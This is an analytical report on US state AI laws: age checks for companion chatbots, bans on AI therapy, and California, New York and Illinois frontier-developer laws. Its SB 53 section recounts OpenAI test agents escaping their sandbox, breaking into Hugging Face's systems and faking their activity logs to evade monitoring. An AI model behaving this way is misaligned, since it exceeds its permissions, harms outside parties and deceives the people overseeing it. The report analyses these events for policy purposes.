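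Other methods estimate a user's age from evidence such as a selfie. A facial system compares the selfie with patterns it has learned from photographs of people whose ages are known. If its estimates are typically off by three years, it can separate most 12-year-olds from most 30-year-olds but can't tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. An operator can therefore set the threshold higher, at 25 for example, and require a second check for anyone who looks younger. Far fewer children then get through, but many young adults have to show an identity document.

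A behavioural system is a classifier that estimates how likely each user is to be a minor from how they write, what they discuss and when they are online. It needs no photograph, but it has no data on new users, so a child may chat for days before the restrictions begin. It will also systematically confuse some groups, such as pupils and their teachers.

An identity document is the most accurate evidence of age if it belongs to the person presenting it. It is also the most intrusive, and some teenagers and adults don't have one.

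Suppose a service has a million users, 10% of them minors, and its age check catches 90% of minors and clears 95% of adults. It would miss 10,000 minors and wrongly restrict 45,000 adults. The table compares this with a stricter setting, which catches 98% of minors but clears only 80% of adults, and with a service where only 2% of users are minors.

| | Base case | Stricter setting | Only 2% minors |
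| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minors among the users | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Adults wrongly restricted | 45,000 | 180,000 | 49,000 |
| Adults as a share of all restricted users | 33% | 65% | 73% |

In the base case, two out of three restricted users are minors. A suicide detector's flags are correct far less often, because users in crisis are much rarer than minors. The stricter setting protects 8,000 more minors but also restricts 135,000 more adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the restriction involves. An adult has little reason to complain about losing push notifications but would have a real grievance if they lost access to the whole service.

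These totals also don't show which minors the method misses. Most of the minors a facial system misses will be 16- and 17-year-olds, who look like adults, and it will catch nearly all 10-year-olds who use their own faces. A regulator should ask for error rates by age, and separately for children who try to cheat, because a method that works on cooperative volunteers may do much worse when a teenager gets an older sibling to take the check.

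### The privacy objection

An operator can't identify minors without checking adults too. In the base case, it would assess a million people to find 90,000 minors. If four-fifths of the 45,000 wrongly restricted adults appealed with an identity document, 36,000 people would have given their legal names to a service that may also store their intimate conversations. A leak that linked names to conversations would be much worse than a leak of either alone. Some adults would refuse to provide a document and stay restricted, and others would leave, including people who use the chatbot because they can't discuss a subject under their own name.

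Operators can reduce this risk considerably by having an outside company check the document, tell them only that the user is over 18, and then delete the document. An age bracket from the user's device reveals even less. Users still have to trust the companies to do what they promise. The behavioural method requires no document, but it analyses every user's private conversations for signs that the user is a minor.

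A better way to limit the damage is to need fewer age checks. Adults don't benefit from a chatbot that makes them feel guilty for leaving or urges them to hide things from their families, so an operator can stop both for everyone without asking anyone's age. But many adults would reasonably object to time limits and bans on sexual or romantic content. A general-purpose assistant could apply most protections for children to everyone, while a romance app could not apply California's to all its users and remain a romance app. States would therefore do well to require age checks only for features that adults may want and children should not have. Georgia comes closest to this, because it ties its duty to estimate users' ages to the risk of sexually explicit content.

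## Where is AI barred from acting as a therapist or other professional?

State rules on AI in professional roles protect adults as well as children and take three forms. A claim ban stops a company from presenting its AI as a licensed professional. A therapy ban stops a company from offering treatment by AI, whatever it calls the product. Conditional permission lets a company offer a mental-health chatbot if it follows certain rules, such as those on privacy and advertising.

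### Prohibition in Illinois and Nevada

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy means any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. After a hearing, the state's professional regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, based partly on the degree of harm.

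The act also limits how licensed therapists may use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or produce treatment plans they haven't reviewed. A therapist who uses AI to help with recorded or transcribed sessions needs the client's written consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

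Illinois also bars therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Suicidal intent is presumably a mental state, so a clinic that used AI to scan clients' messages between appointments for signs of danger might break the law. New York requires companion operators to do much the same thing. Illinois legislators probably didn't intend to forbid such scanning, but the act has no exception for emergencies.

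The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from stating or implying that their AI can provide professional mental health care, or that it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. They also may not knowingly program the AI to make such a claim. The bill separately bans any AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a human provided it. Each violation of either ban carries a penalty of up to $15,000. Therapists may use AI only for administrative tasks, and public schools may not use it to do the mental-health work of their counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

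The words "specifically programmed" probably exclude general-purpose assistants. They clearly cover an app that instructs its model to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to question unhelpful thoughts. ChatGPT may suggest exercises from this therapy because it learned about them in training, but nobody programmed it specifically for therapy.

Illinois exempts "self-help materials and educational resources" that don't purport to offer therapy. A book about anxiety clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that responds to one person's problems counts as "material".

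### Permission in Utah

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (HB 452, 2025) took effect in May 2025. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. It exempts tools that only play scripted meditations or match people with human therapists.

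Suppliers may not sell users' messages or health information, and may share health information only in a few cases, such as with a contractor the chatbot needs to function. They may not use what someone types to choose or tailor advertisements for other products. Any advertisement in the conversation needs a clear label naming its sponsor. The chatbot must also identify itself as AI. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order the supplier to give up money it earned by breaking the law. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* notes that users can't sue under the act.

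The most demanding part of the law, a detailed safety policy, is optional. A supplier that writes one, files it with the state and follows it has a defence if accused of violating professional licensing law. The policy must describe how licensed therapists help to develop the chatbot, how the chatbot responds to acute danger and how the supplier puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. It must also describe regular tests to ensure that the chatbot poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed human. A supplier that is confident it isn't practising therapy can skip the policy and comply only with the rules on privacy, advertising and disclosure.

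Utah has also relaxed its rules for individual companies. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), the state made agreements with Doctronic, a prescription-renewal company, in January 2026 and with an AI psychiatry company in March. In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, complaining that nobody had consulted it beforehand.

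### The laws of 2026

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) describes new laws in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as bans that follow those in Illinois and Nevada. Tennessee's law, however, only forbids developers and deployers to advertise or represent that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional, so it isn't a ban on AI therapy itself. According to LexBlog (2026), the law is less than a page long, and its force comes from individuals' right to sue over violations.

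| State | Claims restricted | Therapy by AI alone | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utah | No new restriction | Allowed, with conditions | May 2025 |
| Nevada | Being or replacing a mental health professional | Banned if "specifically programmed" | July 2025 |
| Illinois | Advertising therapy | Banned | August 2025 |
| Delaware | Titles of doctors, nurses and physician assistants | Not addressed | Approved April 2026 |
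| Vermont | Advertising mental health services | Banned, except in approved studies | June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Being a mental health professional | Not addressed | July 2026 |
| Maine | Advertising therapy | Banned | July 2026 |
| Colorado | Several licensed professions, from January 2027 | Banned | August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Advertising therapy | Banned | June 2026 or January 2027 |

Manatt Health and Orrick's *Rhode Island* give 22 June 2026 as the effective date of Rhode Island's law, while Becker's gives 1 January 2027.

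The therapy bans differ in detail. Maine treats a violation as an unfair trade practice. It also requires therapists who use AI on recorded sessions to tell clients how the tool will store their data, whether the data will be used to train AI and when it will be deleted. Vermont lets professionals prescribe or recommend software regulated as a medical device. Colorado bars public and private insurers from paying for psychotherapy performed by AI, according to Manatt Health. For a company whose business plan depends on insurance payments, that could matter more than a fine.

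The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026) bars a "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from holding a medical or nursing licence or using titles such as "Doctor", "Nurse" or "Physician". It doesn't mention therapists, although Tobey and colleagues list Delaware among the states with laws on mental-health bots. The act applies to the AI itself, which can't pay a fine, and doesn't specify which company is responsible if a chatbot calls itself a doctor.

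Some companion chatbot laws also restrict what chatbots may claim to be. Georgia's and Idaho's forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers, and Nebraska's has a similar rule. Colorado's covers more licensed professions, including health care providers, dietitians and attorneys. It restricts only posing as such a professional, so a chatbot may still explain a lease or suggest a diet with less salt.

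### Can a company tell when it has crossed the line?

A ban on chatbots claiming to be licensed professionals is fairly easy to test, because an auditor can ask a chatbot whether it is a licensed therapist and what its licence number is. Pennsylvania sued the maker of Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that a chatbot presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. The state argues that the company itself violated the existing Medical Practice Act by practising medicine without a licence, so it is seeking an injunction without first proving that a patient was harmed.

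Deciding who made the claim is harder. Tennessee's ban covers what a developer or deployer represents "to the public", which may not include a remark in a private chat from a persona that another user wrote. Nevada's covers what a company *knowingly* causes its AI to claim. A company could argue that it didn't know about a false claim that its AI made spontaneously, though that argument would be much weaker after the first complaint.

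A therapy ban depends on the difference between information and treatment, but a conversation can move gradually from one to the other. For example, a user might ask why they can't sleep, and the chatbot explains that worry often keeps people awake. The user mentions a fear of being fired, and the chatbot suggests writing the fear down next to the evidence for and against it. A week later it asks to see the list, points out a pattern in the user's thinking and sets another exercise. By then it is doing much of what a cognitive behavioural therapist does, even though each message on its own could appear in a self-help book.

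*InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tried to measure how well models stay within such limits. Madad, who works at GiveCare, an initiative that supports family caregivers, wrote 17 scenarios in which a caregiver talks to an AI. The shortest had three to five turns, and the longest had at least 20 spread over several sessions. Four models went through each scenario once, making 68 conversations. Pattern-matching software and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked the replies for diagnoses, treatment recommendations and advice on doses.

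| Model | Score for staying within the limits | Score for detecting crises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 56.3% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.6% | 44.8% |

Madad reports that models usually start with harmless information, such as the fact that stress is common among caregivers, then drift towards diagnosis around the tenth turn ("this sounds like depression") and suggest drugs by the fifteenth. This would be important evidence about therapy bans, but the paper gives no turn-by-turn figures to support it. Its own summary of typical failures, based on 15 preliminary conversations, lists diagnostic language as a main problem in the shortest scenarios, so models can apparently start diagnosing before the tenth turn.

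The scores are also rough. With 17 scenarios per model, a single scenario can move a score by about six percentage points, and no human experts had checked the AI judge's verdicts. Madad wrote all the scenarios, and a planned review by a clinical psychologist had not taken place.

A low score also doesn't mean that a model would break Illinois law, because Madad deliberately set a stricter standard than the act. The test counts "you should try therapy" as a treatment recommendation, whereas Utah's law expressly allows a chatbot to recommend seeing a therapist. In one worked example, a model fails for suggesting that a caregiver space an Alzheimer's patient's pills eight to twelve hours apart, which isn't psychotherapy.

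The four models' ranking for staying within the limits is the reverse of their ranking for detecting crises. With so few models this could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that a model that engages closely with someone's distress is more likely both to notice danger and to offer something that resembles a diagnosis. An operator that trains its model to avoid anything therapeutic might therefore make it worse at the crisis response that other state laws require.

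Filters can help. Madad cites work by Waaler and colleagues in which a chatbot for people with schizophrenia met professional boundary guidelines in only 8.7% of conversations. Adding a filter made up of several AI agents raised that to 67%. To measure drift, researchers would need to ask a model the same question at the start of a conversation and again after 20 turns, and have clinicians judge both answers.

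### Do the bans protect patients?

Supporters of the bans worry most about misplaced trust. Illinois State Representative Bob Morgan spoke of "horror stories" in which AI posed as a licensed therapist and pushed people in crisis towards dangerous behaviour, according to Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists*. Supporters also point out that human therapists have a duty of care, must keep records confidential, and can have their licences revoked. A chatbot has no licence that a board could revoke, and its maker may disclaim responsibility in the terms of use.

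False trust is a good reason to ban false claims, and the lack of a duty of care is a good reason to impose duties on suppliers, as Utah did. Neither justifies a complete ban unless AI treatment is too dangerous even when users know it is AI and suppliers have legal duties. Madad cites Stanford researchers who found that chatbots failed to respond safely to signs of crisis about 20% of the time, compared with 7% for human therapists. A chatbot with that record would not meet Utah's "no greater risk" standard.

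Illinois meant its act to protect patients, and Southern Illinois Now reported that the state also meant it to protect the jobs of its thousands of behavioural health providers. Protecting jobs is a legitimate political aim, but it gives patients no reason to want the ban.

Opponents argue that the bans deprive people of help. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear rather than analysis* warns that Nevada could prematurely deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment. Where therapists are scarce or expensive, people who can't use a chatbot will often get no treatment.

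A randomised trial at Dartmouth College, published in 2025 by Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues, gives this argument some support. It tested Therabot, a generative chatbot they had built for treatment, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, clearly more than among people on the waiting list. That is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no treatment, but it can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when a reply was unsafe, so the trial didn't test how the chatbot performs without supervision.

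At least one AI therapy app, Ash, has left a state. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who tried to download it got a message urging them to write to their legislators. Ash's maker complained that the law had banned apps like Ash but left alone the unregulated chatbots it was meant to control. Another app, Earkick, had stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and instead described it as a self-care tool.

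Ash's complaint is self-interested but largely right. The bans apply most clearly to companies that build a product for mental health and say so openly, while someone in Illinois can still discuss their depression every night with a general-purpose assistant. Utah's approach is better because it gives makers of specialised products a reason to involve clinicians and test for harm, though the safety policy should be compulsory. States that prefer a ban could at least copy Vermont's exception for approved studies. The Illinois and Nevada acts have no such exception, so a company that repeated the Dartmouth trial there might be breaking the law.

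## What do state laws require of frontier AI developers?

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to developers, unlike companion laws and therapy bans, which mostly apply to operators. They largely let each developer decide how to prevent a catastrophe, but require it to publish its plan, follow it and report certain incidents to the state.

### What California dropped

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have gone much further than California's current law. Critics objected to its new liability for harm caused by AI, its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and its rule that cloud computing companies verify their customers' identities, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, Mission Local reported.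 Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security (veto message quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Legislators narrowed this bill too. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists provisions they had removed or weakened by September 2025. They had dropped the requirement for independent audits from 2030 and the protections for contractors who blow the whistle. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm, and removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered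 developer by regulation. A version earlier that year would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, according to another California Assembly analysis, but the enacted law doesn't mention shutdown. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Who is covered, and is computing power the right test?

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can become a frontier model after its first training run.

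A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply only to large ones. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would therefore break the law but could not be fined under it.

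A compute threshold is useful mainly because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold in 2025, although in US government tests they were far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better algorithms also make the threshold less useful over time. If they halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, after three years a developer could match a 10^26 model with an eighth of the operations, and the law would not apply. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and the definition doesn't mention the computing power used to train the large one.

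Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore applies to SB 53 as well. The revenue test can also miss a new laboratory that raises billions from investors and trains a frontier model before it has sold anything. A Michigan bill avoids this problem by using spending instead of revenue. It would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

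California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change these definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Testing a model's abilities would track danger more closely than measuring compute but give developers less notice. It would probably be best to keep the compute threshold and also cover any model that reaches a set score on agreed tests of dangerous abilities. The developer of such a model would learn late that the law applied, but usually before release, when the duty to publish risk assessments begins.

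### What a developer must publish and report

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. They include:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the protections the company then applies
- the use of outside evaluators
- the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters)
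- the risk that a model in use inside the company gets around its oversight.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

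A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can include all this in the system card, a document many companies already publish with each model. Brookings notes that much of the law requires what the major companies already claim to do.

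Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. A large developer must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This wording doesn't itself require an assessment, so whether the company must carry one out depends on what it promised in its framework.

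All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the office will give the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised totals. So few companies train frontier models that the totals may be too small to reveal much.

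SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this restriction to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but it mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a serious danger that breaks no law may therefore have no protection.

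Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Bad publicity and the risk of an investigation probably deter them more than the fine.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of it with California's wording (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

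The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds, the same ten subjects and the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53, but it is stricter in several ways. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. They must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has happened, so they can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and share the cost of running the office.

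New York's office can also make rules, including new reporting requirements, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services can do little more under SB 53 than accept equivalent federal incident reports in place of state ones. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. It is the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, names only these three states.

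| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
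| Whistleblower protection | Mainly safety staff | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The dates for the Illinois law come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the reporting rule from Illinois Senate Republicans (2026), and the penalties from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

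### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face incident?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its models' role in July.

OpenAI is clearly a large frontier developer, and the models involved were almost certainly frontier models. One of them was unreleased, but the reporting duty covers any frontier model, released or not. The incident must also fit one of SB 53's four definitions.

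| Critical safety incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
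| A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The last two definitions concern the model's own behaviour, and incidents under the second will often involve it too. Only the deception definition requires no actual harm. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called this reporting duty a world first and gave the example of a developer that catches a model lying, during routine testing, about how well its controls against helping with a biological weapon work. The developer must report the lie if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

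There is good evidence of deception in the OpenAI case. According to Mission Local, the AI research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI would have relied on such logs to monitor them.

The law makes an exception for deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED reported that the exception expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this is doubtful because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. The example from Wiener's office also supports a narrow exception, since the lie in it occurs during ordinary testing.

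The hardest element to prove is "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test and came nowhere near causing $1 billion in damage. The state could reply that the legal test is risk, and that models which hide their activity while attacking another company are much more likely to cause a catastrophe one day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The state's argument would be stronger the more capable the models that faked the logs were.

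It is therefore unclear whether SB 53 required a report. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published their report later that month, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the definition of deception did not apply.

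The 15-day deadline also has a weakness, because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its models poorly discovers incidents later, so its deadline falls later. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after Hugging Face had contained it, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If a model deceives its developer, the developer may never find out.

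### What officials and OpenAI want to change

Wiener told KQED in July that the law was still strong but the work wasn't finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because it gave the state several ways to act. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

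In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026), though it would be voluntary. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, still urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, helped write the expert report behind SB 53, so the criticism comes from a supporter of the law's approach.

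A simple amendment would add a fifth kind of reportable incident, in which a frontier model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, whether or not anyone is hurt. Both the victim and the developer could recognise such an incident without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The amendment would also cover the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after OpenAI's, which Mission Local reports SB 53 did not cover. It would not burden the state with ordinary cybersecurity reports, because it would apply to attacks by a company's models, not attacks on the company. It would work much better alongside a duty to monitor models during internal tests, because developers can only report incidents they notice.

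New York may not need an amendment, because from January its new office can consider further reporting requirements. The state's 72-hour deadline alone would have made no difference, since New York defines an incident the same way California does.

Several attorneys general are investigating OpenAI without relying on SB 53's incident rule. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led a group of 15 states that demanded an explanation (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). They told OpenAI to preserve its records and said it "may have violated State and federal law", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also opened an investigation. He can draw on a binding agreement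 from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report.

SB 53 could still matter to Bonta's investigation because it requires a large developer to follow its own framework, which must cover the risk that models circumvent oversight during internal use. If OpenAI promised safeguards for internal testing and did not apply them, it broke the law whether or not the incident was reportable.

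### Who checks the companies?

Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from METR and Redwood Research, which could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

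From 2028, Illinois will require a large developer to give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig. But the developer still chooses and presumably pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to be lenient.

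California has taken a voluntary approach to third-party evaluation. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. A California Assembly analysis calls these organizations "super-auditors" because they would judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. The analysis lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor and several technology trade associations as opponents.

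SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes its framework as voluntary. AB 1405 regulates auditors, not developers. So neither law restores the compulsory audits that legislators cut from SB 53, and a developer with something to hide can decline to be audited. The two laws could still be useful if they produce enough qualified auditors to meet Illinois's audit requirement, or a later Californian one. It is also unclear whether the states have the staff and expertise to supervise this work.

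### Should companies write their own rules?

There is a good case for letting companies write their own frameworks, because they have most of the technical knowledge and the technology changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be out of date. Ziosi writes that a state may entrench bad rules if it acts too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. SB 53 lets companies try different methods while the state gathers evidence for later laws. It also makes the companies' promises enforceable.

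The first disputes suggest that these promises are hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this should have triggered the safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026), so it could defend itself by pointing to the vagueness of its own rule.

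The second, stronger accusation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May for laws such as SB 53. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign a tier from one to three for each. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and so alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied, and says the framework explains how its existing safety practices fit the legal requirements.

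That reply doesn't answer the complaint. If OpenAI did not assign the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them without publishing them, it may have broken the separate duty to summarise its assessment results. OpenAI's best argument is that its tests under the older Preparedness Framework were the same assessments with a different name. That argument could work for cyber offence, but the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face incident exposed. These are still allegations, and only Bonta can take them to court. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

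SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because outsiders can much more easily prove that a company broke a specific commitment, such as assigning four tiers to every model, than a vague one, such as to "consider relevant risks". Companies can also weaken their frameworks, provided that they publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days. KQED cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. SB 53 allows such changes under the same publication rule.

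Audits alone won't solve this problem, because an Illinois auditor will check whether a company substantially complied with its duties, and a company can easily comply with a weak framework. States could let companies choose their own methods and thresholds but require them to state in their frameworks which tests they use, which results trigger further protections, and what those protections are. Outsiders could then tell whether a company had crossed a threshold, and the company could no longer defend a breach by calling its own rule ambiguous.

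## How do companies comply when states differ?

A frontier developer can largely satisfy California and New York with one framework, because New York copied most of California's wording. Chatbot operators have a harder task, because the twelve companion laws differ in whom they protect, how often they require notices and what operators must find out about their users. An operator can build one national product to the strictest rules, vary its settings by state, leave a state, exclude minors, or redesign the product so that it no longer meets a state's definition.

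### Five ways to comply

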